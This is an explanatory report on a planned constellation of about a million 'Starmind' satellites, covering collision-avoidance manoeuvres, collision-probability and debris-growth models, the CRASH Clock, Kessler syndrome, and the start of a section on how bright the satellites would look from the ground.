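This figure is a weak argument for Starmind for several reasons. The model's satellites weigh 223 kg and are about 1.5 m across, so two of them have a collision cross-section of about 7 square metres, compared with 1,000 for AI1. Most of them fly very low, where drag soon removes debris. The lowest shell alone holds about 3.5 million satellites and has about 50,000 collisions a year. D'Ambrosio and colleagues had to limit launches into the top five shells, from 725 to 900 km, because too many satellites there filled the lower shells with debris. Their limits allow fewer than 4,000 satellites in those five shells combined, while SpaceX wants up to 245,000 between 707 and 744 km. They also cautioned that they had not checked the model against real data.

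O'Callaghan reported that a later study, from 2024, put the limit between 10 million and 100 million. Miles Lifson, who worked on both studies, told him that the number of satellites is "a really ill-posed way to think about it", because capacity also depends on how often satellites fail, how well they avoid one another and how quickly drag removes debris. Limits based on debris growth can be much lower. *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (Lewis, 2026) finds that Starmind would exceed its limit even if orbit were otherwise empty.

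## Steering the satellites apart

If nobody steered a million Starmind satellites and their orbits were random, two would collide about every 19 seconds. SpaceX therefore depends on avoidance manoeuvres, small engine burns that make a collision less likely when two objects are due to pass close together. In the June video, Dan Huot and Ian Dahl implied that SpaceX can do this for a million satellites.

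### How a satellite avoids a collision

To help operators avoid collisions, the US Space Force tracks objects with radars and telescopes and publishes a catalogue of their orbits. Conventional systems detect each object only a few times a day, according to *Stargaze*, SpaceX's description of its own tracking system. That system uses nearly 30,000 star trackers, the small cameras Starlink satellites use to determine which way they are pointing. The trackers detect passing objects about 30 million times a day.

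Computers then project each orbit forward to produce an ephemeris, a list of predicted positions and speeds that should include an estimate of its error. Starlink publishes predictions for the next 72 hours with error estimates. The errors grow with time, mainly because solar activity changes the density of the upper atmosphere, which changes the drag on each satellite.

Screening software compares the predictions to find conjunctions, or predicted close passes. For each one, it sends the operator a series of warnings, updated as new tracking data arrives. According to the tracking site KeepTrack, the US military began screening every active satellite after the satellites Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 collided in 2009, and the number of warnings rose from hundreds to tens of thousands a day. Most of these warnings require no action.

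To decide which passes do, operators calculate a probability of collision. If the combined error in the two positions is the same in every direction and much larger than the satellites, the probability is roughly

$$P \approx \frac{A}{2\pi\sigma^2}\,e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where $A$ is the collision cross-section, $d$ is the predicted miss distance and $\sigma$ is the typical size of the error. Take two satellites like AI1, with a cross-section of 1,000 square metres and an error of 100 m. A predicted miss of 300 m carries a risk of about 1 in 5,600. At 400 m the risk is about 1 in 190,000, and at 500 m it is about 1 in 17 million.

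An operator moves a satellite when the probability of a collision exceeds a chosen threshold. The common industry threshold is 1 in 10,000, so most operators would move for the 300 m pass and ignore the other two. Starlink's threshold is 3 in 10 million, more than 300 times stricter, so its satellites would also move for the 400 m pass. SpaceX has promised a threshold of 1 in 100,000 for Starmind, about 33 times looser than Starlink's, so Starmind satellites would not move for the 400 m pass.

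The manoeuvre can be tiny. A push forwards or backwards along the orbit changes how long the satellite takes to circle the Earth, so it reaches the danger point early or late. The shift along its path is about three times the change in speed multiplied by the time since the push. A change of 1 cm per second moves the satellite by about 1.3 km if made 12 hours ahead, but by only about 100 m if made an hour ahead.

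The operator then has to publish the new path, because every earlier prediction for that satellite is now wrong. Thiele and colleagues cite a study that found errors of up to 40 km in satellites' estimated positions right after manoeuvres.

### Starlink's record

SpaceX reports Starlink's manoeuvres to the FCC every six months. Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) gives the two earlier counts in this table, and SpaceX's report of 1 July (2026) gives the latest.

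| Six months to the end of | Avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

The latest figure is equivalent to one manoeuvre every 76 seconds. The jump in early 2025 is a poor measure of crowding because, as de Selding pointed out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, SpaceX also lowered its threshold in that period. The rise between the last two periods is more informative. Manoeuvres grew by 39 percent, while SpaceX's averages per satellite imply that the working fleet grew by about 19 percent. If manoeuvres grew with the square of the fleet's size, they would have risen by about 41 percent. This is only one comparison, and debris and other operators' fleets also changed over the same months.

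Starlink has a good safety record. Thiele and colleagues, who worry about crowding, say active management seems to be the only reason there has been no recent major collision between satellites. Giovanni Lavezzi, who studies orbital capacity at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told O'Callaghan that "so far it seems manageable", and added that the problem is how much further operators can push.

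SpaceX also reports 22 events from December 2025 to May 2026 in which a Starlink satellite failed to reduce the risk of a conjunction as intended. In 12 of them, radar tracking of the other object was too inconsistent. Five of these involved one object, RBSP A, which has long booms and an eccentric orbit. Another five events involved newly launched satellites that nobody had screened properly, two involved satellites whose operators supplied poor predictions or none, and three happened because the website that distributes the warnings was down.

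None of the 22 ended in a collision, and a missed manoeuvre usually leaves only a small risk. But at the same rate per satellite, a fleet of a million would have about 4,500 such events a year.

In December 2025 a Chinese spacecraft came within 200 m of a Starlink satellite, according to Gizmodo's *New ‘CRASH Clock’ Warns of 2.8-Day Window Before Likely Orbital Collision*. The Chinese company CAS Space probably launched the spacecraft on 10 December, and SpaceX blames that launch for three of its 22 missed events.

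SpaceX describes another case from late 2025, in which a Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 m from another operator's satellite. Five hours before the pass, the other satellite manoeuvred without notice, cutting the expected distance to about 60 m. Stargaze detected the change, and the Starlink satellite planned its own manoeuvre within an hour.

### How many manoeuvres a million satellites would need

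Starlink's latest count works out at about 42 manoeuvres per satellite per year. How much higher Starmind's rate would be depends on how much of the collision risk comes from its own satellites. Starlink's satellites follow a coordinated pattern, and the ten objects they avoided most often all belonged to other operators. If SpaceX could design Starmind's orbits to keep its satellites clear of one another, the rate per satellite might stay near Starlink's current level. If close approaches within the fleet also required manoeuvres, the rate would grow with the number of satellites nearby.

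The table gives three estimates for a million satellites. The middle one applies the formula for collision probability with an error of 100 m, a threshold of 1 in 100,000 and random orbits within the altitude bands of SpaceX's May layout. It assumes that only one satellite of each pair moves.

| Assumption | Manoeuvres per satellite per year | Manoeuvres by the fleet per year |
|---|---|---|
| Each satellite manoeuvres as often as a Starlink does now | 42 | 42 million |
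| Random orbits, 100 m errors, threshold of 1 in 100,000 | 780 | 780 million |
| Each satellite's rate grows in proportion to the fleet | 4,300 | 4.3 billion |

The lowest estimate is more than one manoeuvre a second. It may be too low even for a well-ordered fleet, because much of Starmind would fly at 700 to 1,000 km, and tracked debris is densest around 800 km. The highest estimate is probably too high, because it is based on the assumption that the new satellites would be no better arranged than the objects Starlink meets today.

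SpaceX's answer is automation. Starlink satellites already plan and carry out their manoeuvres without human approval, so more manoeuvres would not necessarily require more controllers. Fuel is not an obvious barrier either. Even 4,300 manoeuvres a year, each changing a satellite's speed by 1 cm per second, would add up to 43 metres per second, about a third of the speed change a Starlink satellite needs to climb from 300 to 550 km. Late warnings would increase fuel use because they require larger speed changes.

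Predicting the satellites' paths is a bigger problem. At 4,300 manoeuvres a year, a satellite would change course about 35 times within the 72 hours that Starlink's published predictions cover. Each change would require new predictions for nearby satellites, some of which might then have to move too. SpaceX could plan many of these manoeuvres together, which separate operators can't easily do, but it has never had to do so at this density.

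Small risks also add up. In *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026), Hugh Lewis, who studies space debris at the University of Birmingham, says SpaceX is "doing an excellent job" but expects a Starlink satellite to collide with something eventually. By his estimate, each manoeuvre leaves a collision risk of about one in a million, and Starlink will have made a million manoeuvres by about June 2027.

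At that rate, 42 million manoeuvres a year would leave an average of 42 collisions. Lewis's figure is rough, and SpaceX may do better. To expect fewer than one collision a year, it would have to cut the leftover risk to less than 1 in 42 million per manoeuvre.

The close passes that operators ignore also carry some risk. Under the middle estimate's assumptions, if satellites dodged only when the chance of collision was at least 1 in 100,000, the remaining passes would cause about 1,000 collisions a year. Starlink's stricter threshold would cut that to about 30 but require roughly 50 percent more manoeuvres. Orderly orbits would lower both collision figures, but the difference between them is a reason for SpaceX to apply its Starlink threshold to Starmind.

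More accurate tracking would also help. If the tracking error were 1 km instead of 100 m, satellites would have to manoeuvre nearly 40 times as often at the same threshold. Tommaso Sgobba, director of the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, told Pultarova that predictions are now so uncertain that satellites are often "dodging ghosts", wasting fuel to avoid passes that were never dangerous. Stargaze addresses this weakness and is SpaceX's best technical argument that it could steer a larger fleet.

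### Satellites that cannot steer

A satellite that loses power, propulsion or contact with the ground can't be steered away from others. If 1 percent of a million satellites failed and stayed in orbit, 10,000 would be dead. Working satellites could dodge them but would have to manoeuvre more often, while two dead satellites on a collision course would hit each other. If the 10,000 were spread across Starmind's bands on random orbits, the formula for chance collisions gives about 170 collisions between them a year.

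Starlink's failure rate is much lower than 1 percent a year. SpaceX's July report lists four satellites that failed and could no longer be steered between the start of December and mid-June, out of a working fleet of nearly 10,000, or about 0.07 percent a year. SpaceX also lost contact with at least two older satellites that it was already bringing down. It keeps the failure rate low partly by retiring satellites before they fail. Engadget's *Don't lose sleep over reports of 260 Starlink satellites deorbiting* reports 260 deliberate removals in the latest six months.

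At Starlink's failure rate, about 700 of a million satellites would fail each year, and the dead satellites would hit each other slightly less than once a year on average. If none fell out of orbit, there would be 3,500 dead satellites after five years and about 20 such crashes a year. Because these crashes increase with the square of the number of dead satellites, SpaceX would need AI1, a new and much larger design, to be about as reliable as Starlink from early on. Atmospheric drag also helps bring down failed Starlink satellites. SpaceX expects one of its four failed satellites, at about 460 km, to come down within ten months, but most of Starmind would fly far higher, where drag is weaker.

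Operators can't steer satellites around uncatalogued fragments because they get no warning of them. Radars reliably track objects in low Earth orbit only down to about 10 cm across, and smaller pieces can still disable a satellite. AI1's large size would also make it more likely to be hit.

A solar storm can make satellites' positions too hard to predict for even working satellites to steer safely. Storms heat the upper atmosphere, which expands and increases the drag on satellites. Thiele and colleagues report that nearly half of all active satellites in low Earth orbit manoeuvred within three days to hold their altitude during the storm of May 2024. Errors in predicted positions can reach several kilometres in such conditions. With errors of more than about 4 km, the calculated collision risk for two AI1 satellites could never exceed 1 in 100,000, even if they were heading straight for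 each other, so neither would move under the threshold that SpaceX has promised for Starmind. The storm of 1859 was at least twice as intense as the one in 2024.

Software faults are another weak point. In 2019 the European Space Agency had to move a satellite out of a Starlink's way because a bug in SpaceX's alert system had hidden the rising collision risk from staff. SpaceX has automated much more since then, and it reported no long system-wide outage in the latest six months. But satellites that run the same software can all fail in the same way at once.

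### The CRASH Clock

Thiele and colleagues devised the CRASH (Collision Realization And Significant Harm) Clock to measure how much satellites depend on steering to avoid collisions. The clock gives the expected time until a potential collision between two tracked objects if every satellite in low Earth orbit stopped manoeuvring.

To calculate it, they divided low Earth orbit into shells 1 km thick and counted the satellites, rocket bodies and pieces of debris in each. They estimated the collision rate in each shell with the formula for chance collisions in a gas. A pass counted as a potential collision if two satellites came within 10 m of each other, a satellite and a piece of debris within 5 m, or two pieces of debris within 10 cm. Adding the rates for all the shells gives the rate for the whole region, and the clock is the inverse of that total.

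The clock stood at 164 days in January 2018, before Starlink, and at 26 days at the start of 2022, according to the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* web page. It had fallen to 5.5 days by June 2025 and to 2.5 days by 4 May 2026, the latest value in the paper. The first version of the study, from December 2025, gave 2.8 days for June. The researchers corrected this to 5.5 after comments from other specialists, so news reports from December 2025 overstate the danger.

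If the clock reads $\tau$, the chance of at least one potential collision within a time $t$ is $1 - e^{-t/\tau}$. For one day without manoeuvres, the chance is 17 percent at the June 2025 value and 33 percent at the May 2026 value. These percentages cover all tracked objects in low Earth orbit together, but Scientific American's *Satellites Used to Have Months to Avoid Collisions* applied the 17 percent to "the average satellite".

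The most serious objection is that the distances are too large, since two satellites can pass 10 m apart without touching. With distances of 4.8 m, 2.4 m and 10 cm, the June 2025 value is 23 days. Thiele and colleagues defend the larger distances because satellites' solar panels extend far. The choice has little effect on the trend, as the clock's value fell by a factor of about 30 between 2018 and 2025 with either set of distances. Aaron Rosengren, an aerospace engineer at the University of California, San Diego, who did not work on the study, told Scientific American that "the exact number matters less than the trend".

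The clock also assumes random orbits and a sudden end to all manoeuvres, which is an extreme case. A well-designed constellation would keep some of its pattern for a while after its satellites stopped steering. *Assessing and Minimizing Collisions in Satellite Mega-Constellations* (2020) simulated Starlink satellites in orbits designed to keep them apart. All but one of the orbital planes had fewer close approaches than in the original design, though the approaches lost their regular timing as natural forces disturbed the orbits.

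For a full Starmind fleet, the clock would read about 19 seconds, the interval between chance collisions if the satellites were on random orbits, as the clock assumes. In practice, SpaceX would have until the satellites' orbital pattern broke down, and it has not published an estimate of how long that would take.

### Operators who do not share their plans

SpaceX argues that other operators now account for a large part of the collision risk. According to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026), the company says it recorded about 164,000 close approaches over six months that happened within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre. Starlink satellites encountered about 650 other manoeuvring satellites in 2026, and only about half of their operators shared predicted paths. SpaceX publishes its own predicted paths every hour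 and offers other operators free screening.

Michael Nicolls, SpaceX's vice president for Starlink, made the same appeal at the International Astronautical Congress in Turkey. Sayers (2026), in *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle*, reports that Nicolls showed a chart of the operators that do not share. Many were Chinese or Russian, but some were in the United States, Europe and Japan. Even rivals can cooperate, as China and NASA did in October 2025 when they worked together to avoid a collision for the first time.

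Even operators that do share can supply bad data. SpaceX says some have published paths that would take a satellite in a stable orbit down into the atmosphere, and others have understated their errors.

The complaint is fair, but better sharing would solve only part of the problem. Of SpaceX's 22 missed events, seven involved unscreened launches or poor information from operators, while 12 came from unreliable tracking of objects that mostly could not manoeuvre. SpaceX compares the sharing it wants with aviation, where aircraft broadcast their positions and flight plans, but aviation also has controllers who can tell a pilot to turn. The United States is building a civilian service called TraCSS that screens operators' planned paths. The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Welcomes SpaceX as 10th Beta User* describes it as a provider of safety data, and operators still have to agree among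 themselves on who moves.

For now, SpaceX usually moves its own satellites to avoid collisions. Apart from cases covered by standing agreements, other operators' satellites manoeuvred for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the latest six months. This works as long as one company is willing to do nearly all the manoeuvring. If two large automated fleets shared the same altitudes, each would need data on the other's planned manoeuvres, or satellites from both might move into the same space.

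SpaceX told the FCC in July that it "cannot maintain long-term space sustainability unilaterally". This is more cautious than Musk's position, because it acknowledges that the safety of SpaceX's satellites depends partly on other companies and governments. Sgobba wants regulators to require companies to state before getting a licence how many manoeuvres their constellation will need each year and whether the satellites can perform them all.

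Lewis would keep large constellations at separate altitudes, so that their satellites rarely meet. He acknowledges that this favours whoever arrives first, because once one company has filled an altitude, "nobody else can use it".

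## What a collision would do to the rest of orbit

Collisions in low Earth orbit are so destructive because of their speed, which is about 10 km per second on average, according to NASA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. At that speed, each kilogram carries 50 million joules, about 12 times the energy in a kilogram of TNT. An aluminium ball 1 cm across weighs less than 2 grams, but it would hit with as much energy as a car moving at 36 km per hour.

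### How satellites break up

In NASA's standard breakup model, an impact shatters a satellite completely if it delivers at least 40,000 joules per kilogram of the satellite's mass. *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit* (2026) gives the condition as

$$\frac{M_p v^2}{2M_t} \geq 40\ \text{kJ per kg}$$

where $M_p$ is the mass of the smaller object, $M_t$ the mass of the larger one and $v$ the impact speed. At 10 km per second, an object can shatter anything up to 1,250 times its own mass. A fragment of about half a kilogram could therefore shatter a Starlink, while a 3,000 kg Starmind satellite would take 2.4 kg. Lighter fragments leave a crater, but can still knock loose up to 100 times their own mass.

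The best-measured collision happened on 10 February 2009, when Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, hit Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian one, about 790 km above northern Siberia. Iridium 33 weighed 556 kg and Cosmos 2251 weighed 900 kg, according to *The Economics of Orbit Use* (2022). The orbits listed in *Threat Level Estimation From Possible Break-Up Events In LEO* (2024) crossed at about 102 degrees, so the satellites collided at about 11.6 km per second. A direct hit at that speed delivers about 1,000 times the energy needed to shatter them.

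NASA's model also estimates how many fragments a complete break-up produces. The number larger than a size $L$, in metres, is

$$N(L) = 0.1\,M^{0.75}L^{-1.71}$$

where $M$ is the combined mass in kilograms. For Iridium and Cosmos, this gives about 1,200 fragments larger than 10 cm and 62,000 larger than 1 cm. Two 3,000 kg satellites would produce about 3,500 and 180,000. These figures assume that both satellites shatter completely, which a clipped solar wing might not cause.

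The real collision produced more large pieces than the formula predicts. Trackers have catalogued over 2,300 (Gopalan and Honnappa, 2026, *Averting 'Gravity'*), although some may be smaller than 10 cm. Finding them took years. A 2009 list had 1,313 fragments, and the catalogue had 2,199 by the end of August 2012. Nearby satellites are therefore especially vulnerable just after a crash, when many fragments are still untracked.

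Most fragments never enter the catalogue. Liou's *An Analysis of the FY-1C, Iridium 33, and Cosmos 2251 Fragments* reports that this collision and China's destruction of its Fengyun-1C weather satellite in a 2007 weapons test together produced hundreds of thousands of pieces or more, down to a millimetre across. NASA considers millimetre-sized debris the most likely to end a robotic mission by penetrating the spacecraft, because it can damage fuel tanks and other critical parts.

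### How the fragments spread

A crash pushes each fragment into a new orbit. A forward push raises the side of the orbit opposite the crash, and a backward push lowers it. At an altitude of 715 km, a push of 10 metres per second moves that side up or down by about 38 km. In NASA's model, typical pushes are roughly 10 to 100 metres per second, with light, flat pieces thrown fastest.

Starmind's three altitude bands are about 100 and 200 km apart. From the middle of the central band, a velocity change of only 34 metres per second would take a fragment to the band below, and 61 would take it to the one above. Separating the bands keeps working satellites apart but wouldn't stop debris from spreading between them. *SpaceX's million-satellite plan sparks fears of collisions in space* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that scientists made the same point after the FCC's approval.

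Fragments also spread around the globe because the gravity of the Earth's equatorial bulge rotates their orbital planes at different rates. Near 700 km, orbital planes inclined at 30 degrees drift apart by about 0.3 degrees a day if their average altitudes differ by 100 km. Debris from such an orbit would surround the Earth within about three years. From a sun-synchronous orbit, the same spread would take about 20 years.

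### How long debris lasts

Air drag is the only thing that clears fragments from low Earth orbit in large numbers. It lowers a circular orbit at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\rho\,C_D\,\frac{A}{m}\,a\,v_o$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $C_D$ a drag coefficient of about 2.2, $A/m$ the fragment's cross-section divided by its mass, $a$ the radius of its orbit and $v_o$ its speed. Light fragments come down sooner than dense ones. Altitude matters much more, because the air at 975 km is about 200 times thinner than at 500 km.

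The table gives approximate lifetimes at average solar activity. The light fragment has 0.05 square metres of cross-section per kilogram, like an average tracked piece of Cosmos 2251, and the dense one has 0.01.

| Starting altitude | Light fragment | Dense fragment |
|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 6 months | 2 years |
| 575 km | 1.5 years | 8 years |
| 700 km | 11 years | 50 years |
| 975 km | 200 years | 1,000 years |

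These figures are close to NASA's rule of thumb that debris stays in orbit for several years below 600 km, often for centuries at 800 km, and for 1,000 years or more above 1,000 km. Debris falls sooner when the Sun is very active, especially from lower altitudes.

Past break-ups show the same pattern. About 700 of the Iridium and Cosmos fragments, or 30 percent, were still in orbit in 2026, 17 years after the crash. The Fengyun-1C test took place higher, at about 850 km, and about 2,100 of its more than 3,500 fragments, or 60 percent, were still in orbit after 19 years.

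Russia destroyed the satellite Cosmos 1408 much lower, at about 480 km, in a weapons test in November 2021. SpaceNews later reported that 1,122 of its tracked fragments had come down and 661 remained in orbit. The US military squadron tracking them expected that, even from that altitude, the rest would take until about 2033 to come down.

### When debris starts to feed itself

Kessler syndrome takes its name from the NASA scientist Donald Kessler, who described it with his colleague Burton Cour-Palais in 1978. For one band of altitude, a simple balance between new fragments and those that drag removes is

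$$\frac{dF}{dt} = S + F\left(p\,n_0\,n\,\sigma\,v - \frac{1}{\tau}\right)$$

$F$ is the number of fragments heavy enough to shatter a satellite, and $S$ is the number added each year by explosions and by crashes between satellites. The first term in the brackets is the number of new fragments that each existing one causes per year. It depends on the number of satellites per cubic km ($n$), the target area of each satellite ($\sigma$), the impact speed ($v$), the number of dangerous fragments per break-up ($n_0$), and the share of collisions that steering fails to prevent ($p$). The last term is removal by drag, where $\tau$ is how long a fragment stays in the band.

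If each fragment causes, on average, fewer than one new fragment before it leaves orbit, the total levels off. If it causes more than one, the total keeps growing, even if explosions and crashes between satellites stop. Doubling either the number of satellites or the time a fragment stays in orbit doubles the number of new fragments each one causes.

The next table applies this balance to a full Starmind fleet. It assumes that each satellite's body and radiators present a target of 100 square metres, that fragments hit at 10 km per second, and that each break-up produces 112 fragments heavy enough to shatter another satellite. It also assumes that the fragments are dense and start in the middle of each band.

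| Altitude band | Time a fragment stays in the band | New fragments caused by each one if steering prevents 99 percent of collisions | Share of collisions that steering must prevent to stop the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 to 585 km | 2 years | 0.5 | 98 percent |
| 686 to 744 km | 22 years | 9 | 99.9 percent |
| 946 to 1,002 km | 200 years | 80 | 99.99 percent |

With the same quality of steering, debris would die out in the lowest band and multiply in the other two, which would hold about five-sixths of the satellites. This is a rough estimate that ignores fragments that sink from one band into another. The outcome would be several times worse if hits on the solar arrays also shattered satellites, and better if fragments were lighter and left orbit sooner.

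### The critical size of a constellation

Lewis applied a more detailed version of this balance in *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, posted on 31 July 2026. Its main comparison assesses 14 constellations by name, the largest of which is Starmind. The paper reached a wider audience in October through *Experts Warn Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Could Set Off A Debris Cascade*, in which Tiarsmith (2026) incorrectly wrote that Lewis named no constellations.

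Lewis started from a 2001 model by Kessler and Phillip Anz-Meador, which gives the critical number of objects that cannot steer:

$$N_i = \frac{4\pi a^3 v_o\,\rho\,C_D\,(A_f/m_f)}{N_0\,W\,v\,\sigma_f}$$

The numerator describes how quickly drag removes fragments, and the denominator how quickly collisions create them. In the numerator, $A_f/m_f$ is a fragment's area divided by its mass. In the denominator, $N_0$ is the number of dangerous fragments per break-up, which Lewis puts at 112, $\sigma_f$ is the target area a satellite presents to a fragment, and $W$ is a small correction for fragments on oval orbits.

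He then multiplied this number by a factor that accounts for how operators run constellations. Steering raises the critical size, while failed satellites lower it because they cannot dodge and they sink slowly through the altitudes below. The published formula for this factor divides the term for failed satellites by the area of the shell, which would make failures almost irrelevant. That division doesn't follow from the derivation, so it is probably a misprint.

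The model has two thresholds. Above the lower one, which Lewis calls unstable, the number of fragments rises and then levels off, while above the runaway threshold it rises without limit. He assumed that satellites work for five years, that 1 percent fail, and that steering prevents 99 percent of collisions. For each constellation, he also assumed that orbit contained no existing debris and no other satellites.

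Even so, Starmind and China's Guowang exceeded the runaway threshold. Five other constellations exceeded only the unstable threshold, and seven exceeded neither. For satellites like today's Starlinks at 700 km, Lewis gives a runaway threshold of 16,824 satellites. SpaceX's layout allows up to 250,000 satellites in one group between 686 and 718 km, or about 78,000 per 10 km of altitude, the thickness of each layer in his model.

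His main comparison used the size and mass of a current Starlink, but Starmind still exceeded the runaway threshold when he repeated the calculation with SpaceX's figures of 3,000 kg and 800 square metres. The result depends on more than the number of satellites. A planned Starlink service with 15,000 satellites passed both tests, but at 1,800 km, where Blue Origin has proposed to fly some of its data centers, even one satellite would exceed the runaway threshold.

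Several of Lewis's assumptions favour the operators. His model leaves out the old rocket stages and other constellations that share these orbits, manoeuvres that fail, and satellites that explode without being hit. It also spreads satellites evenly around the globe, although those in 30-degree orbits stay in the half of each shell nearest the equator.

Some of Lewis's other assumptions may be too pessimistic about SpaceX. Starlink's recent failure rate of about 0.07 percent a year would come to 0.35 percent over five years, about a third of Lewis's figure. The critical size of SpaceX's constellation would also rise if its satellites avoided more than 99 percent of threatening fragments. Lewis argues that such changes matter only for constellations near a threshold, and he places Starmind far above it.

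The model's biggest limitation is that it does not show whether trouble would arrive in ten years or a thousand, because "runaway" here means growth towards infinity over an infinite period. The model also describes a constellation kept at full size forever, but SpaceX could shrink its fleet if debris began to build up.

### Debris growth without Starmind

Orbit has a debris problem even without Starmind. For its *Space Environment Report*, the European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) simulated 200 years of debris in low Earth orbit, starting from the objects there on 1 January 2025, a year before SpaceX applied for Starmind. It ran each scenario 100 times, with random collisions and explosions. In one scenario, nobody launches anything again and explosions fade out over 18 years. The number of objects larger than 10 cm still rises because the debris and dead satellites already there keep colliding.

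In the other scenario, launches, explosions and disposal continue much as they do now. The collision rate then grows exponentially, and ESA's index of long-term risk reaches four times the agency's first target for sustainability. ESA bases that target on launch traffic in 2014, with operators removing 90 percent of their satellites on time.

The report also contains evidence in SpaceX's favour. Inactive objects account for 96 percent of today's risk on ESA's index, and constellations for only 3 percent. Rocket stages alone account for 65 percent. ESA assumes that active satellites have a 90 percent chance of being disposed of properly, and a dead rocket stage at 850 km scores as far more dangerous than a working satellite at 550 km. But Starmind's satellites would be much heavier than most of today's, and most would fly at or near the altitudes where ESA finds the risk concentrated.

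Other studies have put the limit on a stable population even lower. In 2025 Lewis and Kessler found that low Earth orbit already held more than the critical number of intact objects at altitudes between 520 and 1,000 km. In 1999 Kessler and Anz-Meador had found this only near 900 and 1,400 km. The 2025 study assumed that no satellites could steer, including the Starlinks, and Lewis now considers it too pessimistic. The highest estimates are 10 million satellites or more. O'Callaghan reports that populations of that size would have hundreds of thousands of collisions a year and make some regions of orbit essentially unusable.

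### How fast a cascade would unfold

Experts disagree on whether Kessler syndrome has already begun, according to a review of the literature and interviews cited in *Chain Reactions in Space* (2025). They disagree partly because its early stages look much like ordinary bad luck. After the 2009 crash, Kessler said the next one could be expected in about ten years. Seventeen years later, no two intact satellites have accidentally collided on that scale again, partly because operators have become much better at avoiding collisions.

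Thiele and colleagues expect the first phase to take decades to centuries to develop. They compare a major collision to an oil spill, which does lasting damage but does not immediately stop everyone from working. ESA also describes a cascade that unfolds over centuries.

Those timescales are for a much emptier orbit than SpaceX proposes. In the simple balance above, the number of dangerous fragments in Starmind's highest band would double about every two years if steering prevented 99 percent of collisions, and about every 20 years if it prevented 99.9 percent. So a cascade in a full Starmind fleet could be slow, but only if steering were extremely good and stayed that way as the debris increased.

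Gopalan and Honnappa doubt that it would. They modelled a single band of altitude in which satellites have a limited capacity to process warnings, so the chance that one fails to dodge a fragment rises with the number of fragments:

$$\alpha(q) = \alpha_0 + (1-\alpha_0)\,\frac{q}{q+Q_{\text{sat}}}$$

Here $q$ is the number of fragments, $\alpha_0$ is the failure rate when there are very few, and $Q_{\text{sat}}$ measures the satellites' capacity. When $q$ equals $Q_{\text{sat}}$, satellites fail to avoid at least half of the collisions that threaten them.

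In this model the amount of debris always stays finite. For some launch rates the band can settle into either of two stable states, one with little debris and many satellites, the other with much debris and few satellites. As launches increase, the first state eventually disappears and the band shifts to the second. Cutting launches to just below the tipping point does not reverse the shift. In one example, with a basic failure rate of 5 percent, operators would have to cut launches by 26 percent for the band to recover. With a rate of 0.5 percent, the band could support more launches before it tipped, but recovery would take a 39 percent cut.

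After launches pass the tipping point, the number of fragments can stay low for some time before it jumps. That makes it less reassuring for SpaceX to build Starmind gradually and watch for trouble, because the debris might look normal even after the fleet had grown too large. The numbers in the model are illustrative and not fitted to Starmind, and the model assumes that satellites collide only with fragments, not with each other. *Stochastic Dynamics of Low Earth Orbit Near Full Capacity* (2026) adds that a run of random collisions can start a cascade even below the usual critical threshold.

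### Whether a cascade would close off space

Tiarsmith's article carried a headline warning of a cascade that "closes off space". He also quoted the astronomer Phil Plait, who said that thousands of times more satellites could make the debris threat "apocalyptically worse". ESA (2025) described the same danger more narrowly, saying that a chain reaction could make "certain orbits unusable".

ESA's wording is more accurate. Suppose that 10 million fragments larger than 1 cm were spread between altitudes of 500 and 1,000 km, about as many as would come from 55 collisions that each completely broke up two Starmind satellites. A rocket with a cross-section of 50 square metres that took five minutes to pass through would have about a 1 in 200,000 chance of being hit. A satellite with a 100 square metre body that stayed there would be hit about once a year, usually by a fragment too small to track.

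Losing those altitudes would still be serious. Satellites that photograph the Earth and monitor the weather use many of them, and debris would sink through the lower orbits of crewed space stations. No one can clean up that debris yet. Gopalan and Honnappa report that no mission has removed a piece of debris from orbit, and that the planned ones cost around $100 million each and target large, intact objects.

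### How much low orbits and disposal help

Debris experts broadly agree that flying satellites low helps limit debris. ESA found that its debris outlook improves as launches shift towards orbits where objects stay up for less time. SpaceX is already lowering many of its Starlinks, partly because there is less debris at lower altitudes. By the same reasoning, Starmind's lowest band is much easier to justify than the other two, though even there a crash would leave some fragments in orbit for years.

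Reliable disposal helps because it leaves fewer dead satellites to hit. In Lewis's model, constellations can be larger if operators steer their satellites all the way down to re-entry than if they switch them off and let them sink over five years. ESA says the common target of removing 90 percent of satellites will not reduce the amount of debris, and that the success rate must rise to nearly 100 percent.

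How much reliability helps also depends on altitude. Starmind's satellites would be light for their size, so a dead, tumbling one would take roughly 5 years to come down from 715 km and 75 years from 975 km. At Starlink's recent failure rate, SpaceX would lose control of about 300 satellites a year in each of the two higher bands. The number of dead satellites from the middle band would level off at about 1,400, while the number from the highest band would keep rising for decades, to about 22,000, more than all the active satellites in orbit today.

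## What would be visible from the ground and to telescopes

In the June video, Musk said the satellites would be "so tiny you can't even see them". From the ground, AI1 would look like a point of light at most, but people could still see it if it reflected enough sunlight towards them.

### How bright AI1 would be

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, with lower numbers for brighter objects. A difference of one magnitude is a factor of about 2.5 in brightness, and a difference of five is a factor of 100. Vega, one of the brightest stars, is close to magnitude 0. People can see stars as faint as about magnitude 5 in a moderately light-polluted place. Someone with excellent eyesight can reach about 7 under a very dark sky.

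The International Astronomical Union (IAU) recommends that satellites at 550 km or below be fainter than magnitude 7. The limit tightens with altitude, to about 7.3 at 700 km and 7.6 at 1,000 km, because a higher satellite crosses a telescope's detector more slowly and leaves more light on each pixel.

Boley, Lawler and Rein (2026), in *Rings in the Sky*, estimate a satellite's magnitude by treating it as a matt sphere:

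$$V = -26.77 - 2.5\log_{10}\left[\frac{2\zeta}{3\pi^2}\big((\pi-\phi)\cos\phi + \sin\phi\big)\right] + 5\log_{10}R + k\chi$$

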